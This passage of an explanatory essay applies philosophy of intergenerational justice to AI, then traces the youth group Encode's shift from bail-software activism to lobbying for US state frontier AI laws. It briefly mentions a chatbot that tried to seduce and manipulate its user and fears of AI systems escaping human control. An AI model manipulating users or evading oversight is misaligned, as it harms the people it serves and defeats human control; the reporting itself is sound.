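Jonas also had doubts about greatly extending human life. It would require fewer births, and he asked how right it would be for the old to take the place of youth. He thought a society with few newcomers would lose the curiosity of people seeing the world for the first time. This is an unusual argument for the young because it concerns people who will be young in the future, not people who are young now.

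Jonas's rule is hard to follow literally. Many technologies carry some tiny chance of catastrophe, and refusing them may carry one too, for instance if AI could have stopped a pandemic. Jonas says that ignorance about the consequences is a reason for restraint, but the consequences of restraint are also uncertain. He also acknowledged a deeper problem, that logic alone won't support the imperative, because a person can sacrifice the future to the present without self-contradiction. On what would support it, he wrote "here is where I get stuck".

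### Gosseries on how much, and of what

Gosseries, a philosopher at Louvain in Belgium, divides the problem into how much people owe to later generations and what kind of thing they owe. Suppose people today inherited ten units per head of whatever matters, and a decent life takes five. One rule requires them to pass on ten because they received ten, while another requires only five because that is enough for a decent life.

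With AI, these rules could lead to very different conclusions. If AI left most people comfortable on state payments, with no prospect of earning a living and little influence over their government, they might well have enough income for a decent life. Their situation looks much worse if we measure opportunities or political power, of which they would certainly have less than people in democracies inherited. Much of the argument about AI and work is about which of these to measure.

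Gosseries also warns against asking too much of people alive now. There may be so many future people that small gains to each would outweigh enormous sacrifices today. He observes that people fear doing too little for the future when they act as activists, but struggle to avoid sacrificing too much for it when they work as theorists. Both campaigners for a pause and those who defend a reckless race to build AI because it could benefit trillions of future people should take this warning seriously.

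Gosseries's most useful point for AI companions is that a generation doesn't fulfill its duty if it leaves less behind and brings up its children not to miss it. Children could be brought up this way because people learn what to want from the generation before them and from the world they find. If children who grow up with chatbot friends say they are content, it doesn't follow that adults have treated them fairly. Jonas had a similar thought about people who had lost their dignity and didn't protest, whose silence he called the gravest accusation of all.

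This reasoning is awkward for youth-led groups because it supports their case against AI companions but also permits adults to overrule what young people say they want.

### The non-identity problem

All of this assumes that people today can wrong the unborn. The British philosopher Derek Parfit found a serious difficulty with that assumption. His examples were about natural resources and nuclear waste, but the problem arises equally with AI. Suppose that a government has to choose between strict and lax rules. The lax rules make life slightly better for two centuries, and then AI systems that society has come to depend on fail and kill thousands of people. The argument that Parfit (1984) sets out in *The Non-Identity Problem* would go like this:

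1. Each person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later, it would have been somebody else.
2. Large policies affect whom people meet and when they have children.
3. These effects spread until, after a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.
4. So the people whom the failure kills or injures owe their existence to the lax rules.
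5. If their lives were worth living overall, the lax rules were not worse for them, because under the strict rules they would never have existed.
6. If a choice is wrong only when it is worse for someone, the lax rules were not wrong.

Fairly small events are enough for the second step, though it sounds fanciful. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions a 1974 British miners' strike that made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, its student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies. AI would probably have a larger effect than either, if only by changing where people work and how they meet.

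Few people accept the conclusion, and Parfit didn't. He compared two medical programmes that would each prevent the same disability in 1,000 births a year. One would treat pregnant women. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so they would have different children. If a government cancelled the treatment, the children born with the disability could complain that they would otherwise have been healthy. Children born with it because the government cancelled the advice couldn't say this, since they would otherwise not have existed. Parfit was still inclined to think both programmes equally worthwhile, and he denied that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off.

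Deciding what should replace that principle is harder. One option is to judge outcomes by how much well-being they contain, whoever enjoys it. But the simplest version implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this conclusion "repugnant", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* treats avoiding it as one of the main tests for any solution.

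Another option is to change the meaning of harm. On a threshold view, a choice harms people if it leaves them below a decent standard, even if they wouldn't otherwise have existed. This view covers an AI disaster that leaves people hungry or enslaved, but not one that makes good lives less good than they could have been. Gosseries prefers to drop the concept of harm and say that an unjust choice can wrong people without harming them. Unruh (2024) replies in *On Axel Gosseries's What is Intergenerational Justice?* that solutions based on harm are more promising than they may seem.

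Extinction raises a different difficulty because there would be no later people to have a complaint. Many philosophers deny that merely possible people have a right to exist. Someone can still hold, as Parfit did, that extinction would be terrible because of the good lives it would prevent. But if AI killed everyone, the clearest victims would be the people alive at the time.

### Why living young people are on firmer ground

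None of this applies to a person who is 15 today, because they already exist and will be the same person under strict rules or lax ones. We can judge whether lax rules harmed them by comparing their life with how it would otherwise have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about decisions that affect our contemporaries. So "our generation" is a much safer phrase for a campaigner than "future generations".

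The protection doesn't extend to children who haven't been conceived yet, such as the minors of 2046. But the problem arises only when a choice comes before conception and influences it. A company that sells a manipulative chatbot to a ten-year-old in 2046 will harm that child in the ordinary way, and so will a regulator who allows the sale.

Duties to the living may also indirectly protect the unborn. Today's teenagers will probably have duties to their own children, and older people could wrong the teenagers by leaving them unable to fulfil those duties. Each generation then has obligations only to people it overlaps with, but these obligations form a chain that extends to later generations. *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, a reply to Gosseries, finds arguments from overlap more promising than his attempt to separate justice from harm. The chain might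 break if a danger affected no one for centuries, but few of the dangers that youth campaigners worry about are like that.

Parfit did not want the non-identity problem to make anyone care less about the distant future. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a passage in which he admits that he would be tempted to suppress the argument.

### Four objections

Economists often point out that later people will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be more than three times as rich in 60 years, and it seems unfair to make a cleaner today pay for their comfort. This is a good reason not to spend huge sums now on small financial benefits for posterity, but it doesn't justify ignoring deaths or the loss of political freedom, since being rich doesn't make up for either. A death also doesn't matter less because it happens later. Parfit noted that if governments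 discounted the future by 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The prediction that later people will be richer also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong, which is the point in dispute.

Delay can also wrong young people, who stand to inherit AI's benefits. A 19-year-old with an incurable cancer has a stronger interest in faster medical research than most pensioners do. If a government blocked a treatment that would have saved that person, it could hardly justify the decision as being for the sake of the young.

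A campaigner might reply that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit, or that a government can lift a pause but can't reverse a catastrophe. Neither reply would much comfort a patient who was going to die during the pause. The objection probably has no complete answer, though it applies mainly to a long halt to development.

Another objection is that everyone is young once. Laws stop 14-year-olds from driving and voting, and few people think this unjust, because everyone has to wait the same number of years. Such laws treat people equally over their whole lives, even though they treat age groups differently. By this standard, an age limit on AI companions would also be fair, provided it stayed in force for later children.

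The test fails when only one cohort bears the burden. If firms hire fewer 22-year-olds because of AI, today's graduates won't get the lost years back at 50, and today's 50-year-olds didn't face this at 22. Likewise, a 16-year-old will be able to vote at 18, but that will be too late to affect an irreversible decision made two years earlier. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure adds in *Justice Across Ages* (2021) that equality over whole lives isn't enough if one age group dominates or demeans another in the meantime.

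Older people may reasonably ask why their lives should count for less. If years of life are what matter, a death at 20 is much worse than a death at 75. Health economists make similar calculations when they compare treatments, and many people would give a scarce transplant to the 20-year-old. But murdering an 80-year-old is as serious a crime as murdering someone younger.

Campaigners don't have to settle this. They can ask for everyone's interests to count equally, whatever their age, and argue that young people's interests currently count for less because the young have so little influence. This is a more modest claim than saying the young have "the greatest stake in what happens next", and it won't always favour them. If a pause would deprive older people of treatments they need, that loss would count as much as an equal loss to the young.

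### Giving the future a say

Jonas complained that representative governments respond only to present interests. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote. Reformers have proposed several remedies, though some do more for teenagers than for people not yet born.

Lowering the voting age is the simplest reform. Austria lowered it to 16 in 2007, and the British government announced in 2025 that it would do the same for UK-wide elections. Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger studied Austrian voters before the 2009 European election and found that 16- and 17-year-olds chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. In Britain the change would add only about 3% to the electorate, so it would probably have little effect on AI policy, but it would directly address the complaint that young people have no say.

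In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested a more radical scheme, which would give votes more weight the younger the voter. In one version, the vote of a person under 28 would count six times as much as that of a person aged 68 or over. MacAskill hoped this would make politics less short-sighted, because younger voters have more of the future ahead of them.

Under a scheme that gives younger people heavier votes, people who are already 70 would get the lightest vote, having had only an ordinary one at 20. The defence that everyone would have the heavier vote once therefore fails for them. Young voters may also care more about this year's rent than about the next century. Where AI safety conflicts with faster medical progress, the scheme would give more weight to the people who can most easily wait for new treatments.

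Other reformers want a commissioner to speak for future generations. Gosseries is wary of calling this representation, because people who can't vote or deliberate today can't authorise anyone to represent them. But he thinks institutions can become more sensitive to the long term.

The best-known example is in Wales, where a 2015 law requires public bodies to take account of future generations. A commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and publishes recommendations. The commissioner has no veto, but the bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations or explain publicly why they won't.

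The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport expected to cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector supported the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019 because of its cost and its effects on nearby wetlands. Howe's campaign may have strengthened those arguments, but it is hard to say whether he would have decided differently without it. The law has proved weak in court. In 2019 a judge refused to let opponents of a school closure challenge it under the law, and called the law's duties vague and aspirational.

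A similar commissioner could press public bodies to think harder before buying AI systems for schools or hospitals. But private companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, and the Welsh law doesn't cover them. Such offices are also easy to abolish, and the future people they represent can't vote to save them. Israel's parliament created one in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. In 2012, Hungary folded its ombudsman for future generations into a general office.

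### The UN declaration

In September 2024 the member states of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, so it doesn't cover today's youth campaigners. The pact deals with living young people separately and promises them a larger part in decisions.

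The declaration isn't legally binding, so it wouldn't by itself give anyone grounds for a legal case like those young people have brought over climate change. It refers mainly to the needs and interests of future generations, which lets governments avoid deciding whether the unborn can have rights.

The declaration is brief and balanced on technology. Governments promise to use the benefits of new technologies, reduce the risks through better governance and narrow the gap between people who have access to them and people who don't. Jonas would have found this far too weak, since it contains no absolute ban on gambling with humanity. The Global Digital Compact, which states adopted on the same day, contains more concrete promises on AI and led to an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly plans to return to the declaration at a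 high-level meeting in 2028.

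## How did Encode change from a student network into a lobbying group?

Encode has probably done more than any other youth-led group to spread the generational argument. It began with a dispute about bail in 2020, when California was about to vote on whether risk-scoring software should help decide who waits for trial in jail. Revanur, then a high-school student in San Jose, had read about racial bias in such software. She noticed that few young people were campaigning on the issue, according to The Williams Record, the student newspaper at Williams College, where she studied before moving to Stanford.

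### Proposition 25

The vote was on Proposition 25, a referendum on a 2018 state law. The law abolished cash bail, under which people pay for their release after an arrest and those who can't pay stay in jail. Judges would instead use risk assessments to help them decide whom to release, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020). A "yes" vote kept the law and a "no" vote struck it down.

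A risk assessment estimates how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested again, using facts such as age and past arrests. Opponents worried that arrest records partly reflect where the police look for crime. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the software will rate them as more dangerous, and judges may keep more of them in jail. The Hindu links Revanur's objection to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that one widely used tool gave higher-risk ratings to 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend in the next two years, compared with 23% of the white defendants who didn't.

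There was a good case for the law. The Public Policy Institute of California forecast that about 40% of the people then spending more than two days in jail on misdemeanour charges would get out within 12 hours under the new law, HuffPost reported. The institute also expected jails to hold 49% of Black people and 37% of white people for risk assessment, so the law would have freed many people sooner without closing the racial gap. Bail companies stood to lose their business, and according to VentureBeat, bail industry groups put the referendum on the ballot.

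Revanur started Encode Justice, as the group was then called, with 15 other teenagers, most of whom she knew from school. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters, according to a CNN story carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ. *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), by the privacy group EPIC, records that 56% of voters rejected the measure in November.

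Encode Justice later said that it had "helped defeat" the measure by 13 points. That is fair, but sixteen teenagers can't have accounted for much of a margin of well over a million votes. The result also left cash bail in place, so a student who cared about poor defendants could reasonably have campaigned for the measure.

### The chapter years

The volunteers stayed together after the vote and began campaigning against surveillance. In 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, they supported a national ban on facial recognition and joined the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union in a week of student action against the technology's use in schools.

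Published membership figures vary mainly because they come from different dates. The Williams Record reported 600 students in May 2023. Encode Justice said "nearly 900" in October 2023, although InfluenceWatch still listed 600 that month, presumably from an older page. The group claimed 1,000 members, all under 25, in May 2024 and 1,300 in press releases late that year, as it was dropping "Justice" from its name. All these numbers come from the group, and they presumably count everyone from chapter heads to students who once filled in a form.

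At its height the network had more than 50 self-governing chapters in American states, on campuses and abroad. The digital rights organisation EFF (2024) interviewed the North Carolina chapter. Its members had run a workshop on AI in policing and lobbied Cary's city council to pass a model bill on police surveillance. They had also lobbied the state legislature over social media addiction and young people's data, and written a policy memo for a national project on state AI laws.

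Encode Justice said that it had contributed to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle, and that its workshops had reached more than 20,000 students. The workshops are easier to credit to the group, since other organisations also campaigned for the surveillance ordinances.

### The 2023 letter

In May 2023 Encode Justice and nine other youth organisations wrote to Congress and the White House science office. They asked for more young people on the boards that oversee and advise on AI, and for better technical knowledge in government. The Hindu reports that they also wanted audits of AI products and an independent regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, so the comparison implied much tougher rules than AI companies faced.

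Revanur told The Williams Record that Congress was full of people who were "very old, very out of touch with technology". The press had begun calling her "the Greta Thunberg of AI", and in July 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris invited her to a White House discussion. The invitation was good publicity, but it gave her much less influence than a seat on an oversight board would have.

At the time, Revanur described the letter as a turning point, because the group had until then been rather sceptical about the risks of generative AI. She also expected the group to take more direct action and perhaps use "more confrontational" methods, since it had young people on the ground, but it went on to do nearly the opposite.

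### What ChatGPT changed

Revanur explained the change of focus in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk. In 2020 she had expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, starting with areas like criminal justice. She thought the systems wouldn't be good enough, but that people would defer to them anyway for efficiency. She now fears that people are underestimating what AI will be able to do.

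Friends had tried and failed to persuade her of this view before OpenAI released ChatGPT in her first year of college. Using language models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been, and she decided she had to extrapolate much further to avoid being surprised again.

In 2023 Revanur had given a slightly different account, in which the decisive moment was reading a newspaper article about a chatbot that tried to seduce and manipulate its user. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since both describe someone who doubted the technology until she saw what it could do. Neither includes an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. ChatGPT was good evidence that she had underestimated the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of later systems, which also depends on how those systems will behave.

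Her old and new worries are both about people giving machines authority that they can't easily take back, but they would call for different remedies. Auditing bail scores for racial disparities would help with bias but do almost nothing about a superhuman system that pursues its own aims.

The new concern was already prominent by October 2023, when Encode Justice published a letter with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) asks Congress for a federal licensing system, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. A developer could release an advanced system only after showing that it was safe, fair and reliable and that its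 benefits outweighed its risks. A regulator could therefore block a model without having to prove that it was dangerous.

The signatories rejected what they called a "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophe. They had a point about policy, because one licensing office could test for both. A small organisation has a harder time avoiding the choice because its staff have limited time.

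### AI 2030

The platform of May 2024 was the group's fullest attempt to do everything at once. It has 22 demands under five headings:

| Heading | Demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection | 9 | Labels on AI-generated content; a right to opt out of chatbots and targeting algorithms |
| Rights and freedoms | 4 | Public impact assessments; a way to seek redress in court or from an agency |
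| Economic future | 3 | Research funding for AI that assists workers; openness to a basic income |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | A treaty against offensive weapons without meaningful human control |
| International cooperation | 4 | A global authority; a shared safety institute |

Most of the platform's material on catastrophic risk is under the last heading. Revanur and colleagues wanted a global authority to set safety standards and track large computing resources, and a research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also asked governments to track the training of large models within their own borders, require tests of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable. The bail software of 2020 was now one example among many, under the heading on rights.

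The signatories came from camps that often disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn about losing control of AI, signed alongside Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher known for work on present harms. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed too. The platform was broad enough for all of them to support, but it's hard to know how many would have chosen the same three demands as their top priorities.

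Revanur and colleagues called online anonymity a "core right" and said that people shouldn't have to verify their identity. That demand has since become awkward because some of Encode's present allies want to ban AI companions for minors, and such a ban is difficult to enforce without checking users' ages.

### Giving up the volunteers

In late 2024, Encode described itself in several ways. In a press release about the death of Sewell Setzer III, it called itself the world's "first and largest youth movement" for safe AI. In another, about a new federal policy on AI and nuclear weapons that it had helped to develop, it called itself a "leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" and didn't mention youth. Presumably the staff thought that defence officials would care less about its members' ages.

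A recruitment sheet from 2025 or later shows Encode still looking for volunteer organisers abroad, who would run workshops and write at least one policy report on their own country. But by August 2026 Encode was calling itself "a small advocacy team" and promising to make AI work for the American people. Its homepage lists ten staff but gives no membership figure.

Revanur gave 80,000 Hours mostly practical reasons for the change. It was hard to keep unpaid high-school and college students motivated. The group could get many of them to phone their member of Congress, but the calls seldom produced the political results it wanted, and the benefits didn't justify the effort.

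She also gives a reason of principle, which is that she doesn't think she can call herself "the voice of the people" when people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed. This is a change from AI 2030, in which a group of 1,000 said it represented "millions of young people across the globe". The later position is easier to defend, but it weakens "our generation" as a slogan.

The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), objected that the public is now angry about AI, which should make this a better time for a grassroots campaign than 2020 was. Revanur replied that such networks are very hard to build. That may be true, but Encode's record can't show whether hiring professionals worked better than a network of 1,300 volunteers would have in 2026. Its biggest successes came after it hired professionals, but also after ChatGPT's release, when many more politicians were paying attention.

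Encode now lobbies in the ordinary way, though its lobbyists are rather young. It spent $50,000 on federal lobbying between April and June 2025, a small sum in Washington, according to a disclosure report filed with the U.S. Senate (2025). Its two registered lobbyists were Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, who both helped write AI 2030. They worked on the moratorium on state AI laws, the federal bill against intimate deepfakes and defence spending on AI reliability. Encode later hired an outside firm, TheGroup DC, for another small sum, $90,000 over three filings, according to Congress.wiki.

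Encode has also changed its legal form. In 2023 it was a project of Future Incubator, which handles money and administration for youth groups. It is now a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may lobby without limit but usually can't offer its donors a tax deduction.

In California, an outside organisation can co-sponsor a bill, which means formally backing it and helping to negotiate its text. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53. Revanur says this put the group "in the room" while legislators settled the details. In 2023 Encode had been asking officials to include young people, but by 2025 it was included because it was useful to the senator who wrote SB 53.

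This work needs people who can read legislation closely. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) described Encode as a three-person organisation. Encode's 2026 staff biographies include one lawyer who had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and another who had advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Seve Christian, who runs its California policy, was previously the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Lobbying groups often hire people from government, who bring contacts as well as expertise.

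Encode probably still counts as youth-led, since Revanur is about 21 and the two executive directors are in their mid-twenties. But she told The Williams Record in 2023 that the group should stay "in the hands of a true young person" and that she wanted to hand it over soon. Three years later she was still its president. A teenager could take over a network of school chapters fairly easily, but would find it much harder to take over an office of lawyers whose influence depends on years of relationships with legislators.

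### The coalition that replaced them

Encode now brings together groups that already have strong views on some part of AI. Revanur's list includes conservative family organisations, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who don't want software to copy their voices. Billen runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies. Revanur prefers this to speaking for the public, because a bereaved mother can describe what happened to her family without Encode having to interpret it.

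The coalition's main purpose so far has been to stop preemption. Encode is the first signatory, followed by the children's groups Fairplay and Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance, on a letter asking senators to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The letter's closing appeal mentions harm to children, scams against the elderly and fakes of performers, but gives little sign of Encode's concern about AI escaping human control.

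This is why some people in AI safety fear that coalitions weaken a group's aims. If every partner has to agree, the group may ask only for what nobody objects to, and few parents' groups will use their influence to push for oversight of frontier models.

Revanur calls the concern fair and has three replies. Opposing something together is easier than agreeing on an alternative, which helps in a fight against preemption. Encode keeps firm limits on what it will support, so its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks partners' child-safety bills for their effect on free speech. And allies who have worked together for a year tend to trust one another, so a phone call can often resolve an objection to a line in a bill.

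The first reply works only while there is something to oppose, which is a large concession. Congress would have to pass a law to control catastrophic risk, and the singers and family groups have no particular reason to care about most of what it would contain. The limits on free speech grounds keep Encode from supporting bad bills but don't get its own priorities into good ones. There is some evidence that Encode can still do that by itself. Revanur says its negotiators kept a provision in SB 53 on models that companies use only internally, despite pressure from industry.

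Encode's demands have become more modest as its fears have grown. In 2023 the group wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. Revanur now favours requiring all companies to do what a few already do voluntarily, such as publishing a safety plan. She thinks asking for too much too early can backfire, and says SB 1047 may have been an example. She expects tougher measures to become possible later, perhaps after a serious cyberattack. If AI is improving as fast as she thinks, there may be little time to wait for such an attack.

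Revanur also warns that politics rewards people for delivering a message well, and that advocates can become very good at delivering one they have never examined. She says she started so young that she has had to make herself step back and ask what she might be getting wrong.

### Who pays for it

In its early years, Encode Justice got most of its money from the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. Smaller supporters included the We Are Family Foundation and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations.

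The current list, on Encode's *Donate* page, is rather different and includes the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. But it accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees, and says it has received some from employees at every one of them.

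Conservative critics mostly argue that Encode's funding shows it is a left-wing project. InfluenceWatch says Encode Justice pushes for "governance and censorship" of AI and stresses Omidyar's politics. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* presents the group as one of several with left-wing ties promoting regulation in Republican states. Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Examiner article itself notes that Encode has promoted Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, as well as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg.

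David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued more broadly in Fortune (2025) that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI. Open Philanthropy isn't on Encode's published list of funders, so this charge doesn't directly apply to Encode.

Left-wing critics of AI safety philanthropy in general have long complained that rich technology donors draw attention from present harms, such as biased policing, to speculative disasters. Encode's history looks like a good example, since it began with a focus on biased software in the courts, but none of the eight recent wins on its homepage concerns biased algorithms.

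The timing counts against both stories, at least in their simple forms. Omidyar, a left-leaning donor, was still the main funder in May 2023, when Revanur announced the change of direction and the group began to move away from racial justice. The change seems to have started before the AI safety funders became important. But donors can shape a movement without telling anyone what to say, because they decide which groups can afford staff. A student network that had kept working only on bail software might have found it harder to pay ten people.

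OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk or another competitor was behind its critics, and it subpoenaed Encode in 2025. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi reprints Calvin's answer that Musk "doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him". Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but Encode didn't exist then, and it would be a stretch to call that funding Encode.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund raises a stronger question about conflicts of interest. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as its funder for that year. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Encode's funding rule covers executives and doesn't mention investors. Tallinn was warning about AI risk long before Anthropic existed, so commercial interest is an unlikely motive,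 but a group this strict about conflicts of interest should expect people to ask. Encode could answer many of these questions by publishing the size and date of each grant.

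## How have politicians responded, and which laws followed?

Two months after Encode Justice wrote to Congress and the White House in 2023, Revanur met Vice President Kamala Harris. Harris had invited the heads of ten consumer, labour and civil rights groups to discuss AI on 12 July, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). Most of the other guests ran much larger organisations, such as the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and AARP, which lobbies for people over 50.

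In TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), guests at the meeting described a substantive discussion. According to the White House summary, their examples were scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. None was about young people. Everyone agreed that more work was urgently needed, but the summary records no commitment to a particular measure. President Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It would be hard to trace any part of the order to one of the meeting's ten guests.

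The campaigners had also asked for seats on the boards that advise the government on AI. When the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board in April 2024, it appointed two people from the Harris meeting, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. It also appointed the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but nobody from a youth group.

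Testimony to Congress has not achieved much more. Emma Lembke, a founder of Design It For Us, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in February 2023 about growing up on social media and asked for laws to protect children online. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had campaigned for, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it in that Congress.

### California's first attempt

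Encode had far more influence in Sacramento, where an outside organisation can help to write a bill. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, described how SB 1047 was written in an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, became interested in catastrophic risk by talking to people in the city who worried about it. He published a bill that stated his aims without the legal detail, then found three organisations to help him add it: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin then worked.

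A co-sponsor in California typically suggests wording, finds witnesses and supporters, and helps the legislator respond when committees or companies want changes, but the legislator makes the decisions. Calvin says Wiener was deeply involved in the details and wanted to be sure he understood and agreed with what the co-sponsors proposed.

By late August 2024 the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and versions of those models that cost at least another $10 million to adapt. No existing model was that expensive. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could cause "critical harm" and publish the results. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year and a way to shut down every copy under their control. If a developer broke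 the rules and its model caused critical harm, the state could have held the developer liable.

Calvin called the bill modest because it mostly turned promises companies had already made into legal duties. Ten months earlier, Encode had asked Congress for a licensing system, which the bill didn't create.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the bill's loudest opponent, while Google and the trade association TechNet lobbied against it more quietly. The computer scientist Yann LeCun called many of the risks science fiction. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thought it was too early for such specific rules and that they should come from the federal government. Calvin replied that California had acted on data privacy and green energy when Congress was stuck, and that Congress might take a very long time to act on AI. He suspected that many opponents cared less about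 this bill than about stopping the ones that would follow.

Critics had a better point about models that anyone can download. Pelosi cited a letter by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, that said the shutdown rule applied to these models, which Calvin says is wrong. But the original developer would have stayed responsible for any version that someone else adapted for less than $10 million. A company that gave its model away would therefore have risked liability for versions made by strangers, and some companies might have stopped giving their models away.

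The legislature passed SB 1047 that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also focuses on the largest developers.

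### The second attempt

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including Li, to advise on frontier AI. They recommended that the state require more openness from developers and protect employees who report dangers. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they must not punish whistleblowers.

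Encode again co-sponsored the bill, this time with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that they had to negotiate away the third-party audits, which she considered central to the original bill. The shutdown requirement was also dropped.

Revanur is proudest of the clause that covers models companies use internally. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, or may never release it. Revanur said that in May 2026 the most capable models in existence were not available to the public. A law that applied only to released products would not cover what those models did inside the company, such as helping to design their successors.

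SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Revanur says it also gives employees a secure channel for warning the state about such risks. She says this part of the law survived industry pressure mainly because Encode negotiated hard. It still relies heavily on what companies choose to assess and on whether employees speak up.

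### New York and Illinois

Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with rules close to California's. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York also initially adopted an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

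Encode campaigned for the act, though organisations usually have a smaller role in negotiations outside California than in it. Revanur says the work in New York was easier because California had gone first. Other governors could see that Newsom had received credit for signing a law on AI, and that a legislature could withstand the lobbying.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It copies most of the California law but also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The developers must publish redacted versions of the audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. They have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or injury. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation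 and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Bill | Main duties for large developers | Third-party audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, tests, means of shutting models down, liability for critical harm | Every year | Vetoed, September 2024 |
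| SB 53, California | Public safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Dropped | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Close to SB 53 | Every year from 2028 | Signed, July 2026 |

The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for leaving AI regulation to the states (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said the harms were not theoretical and compared the law to government safeguards on cars, electricity and air travel.

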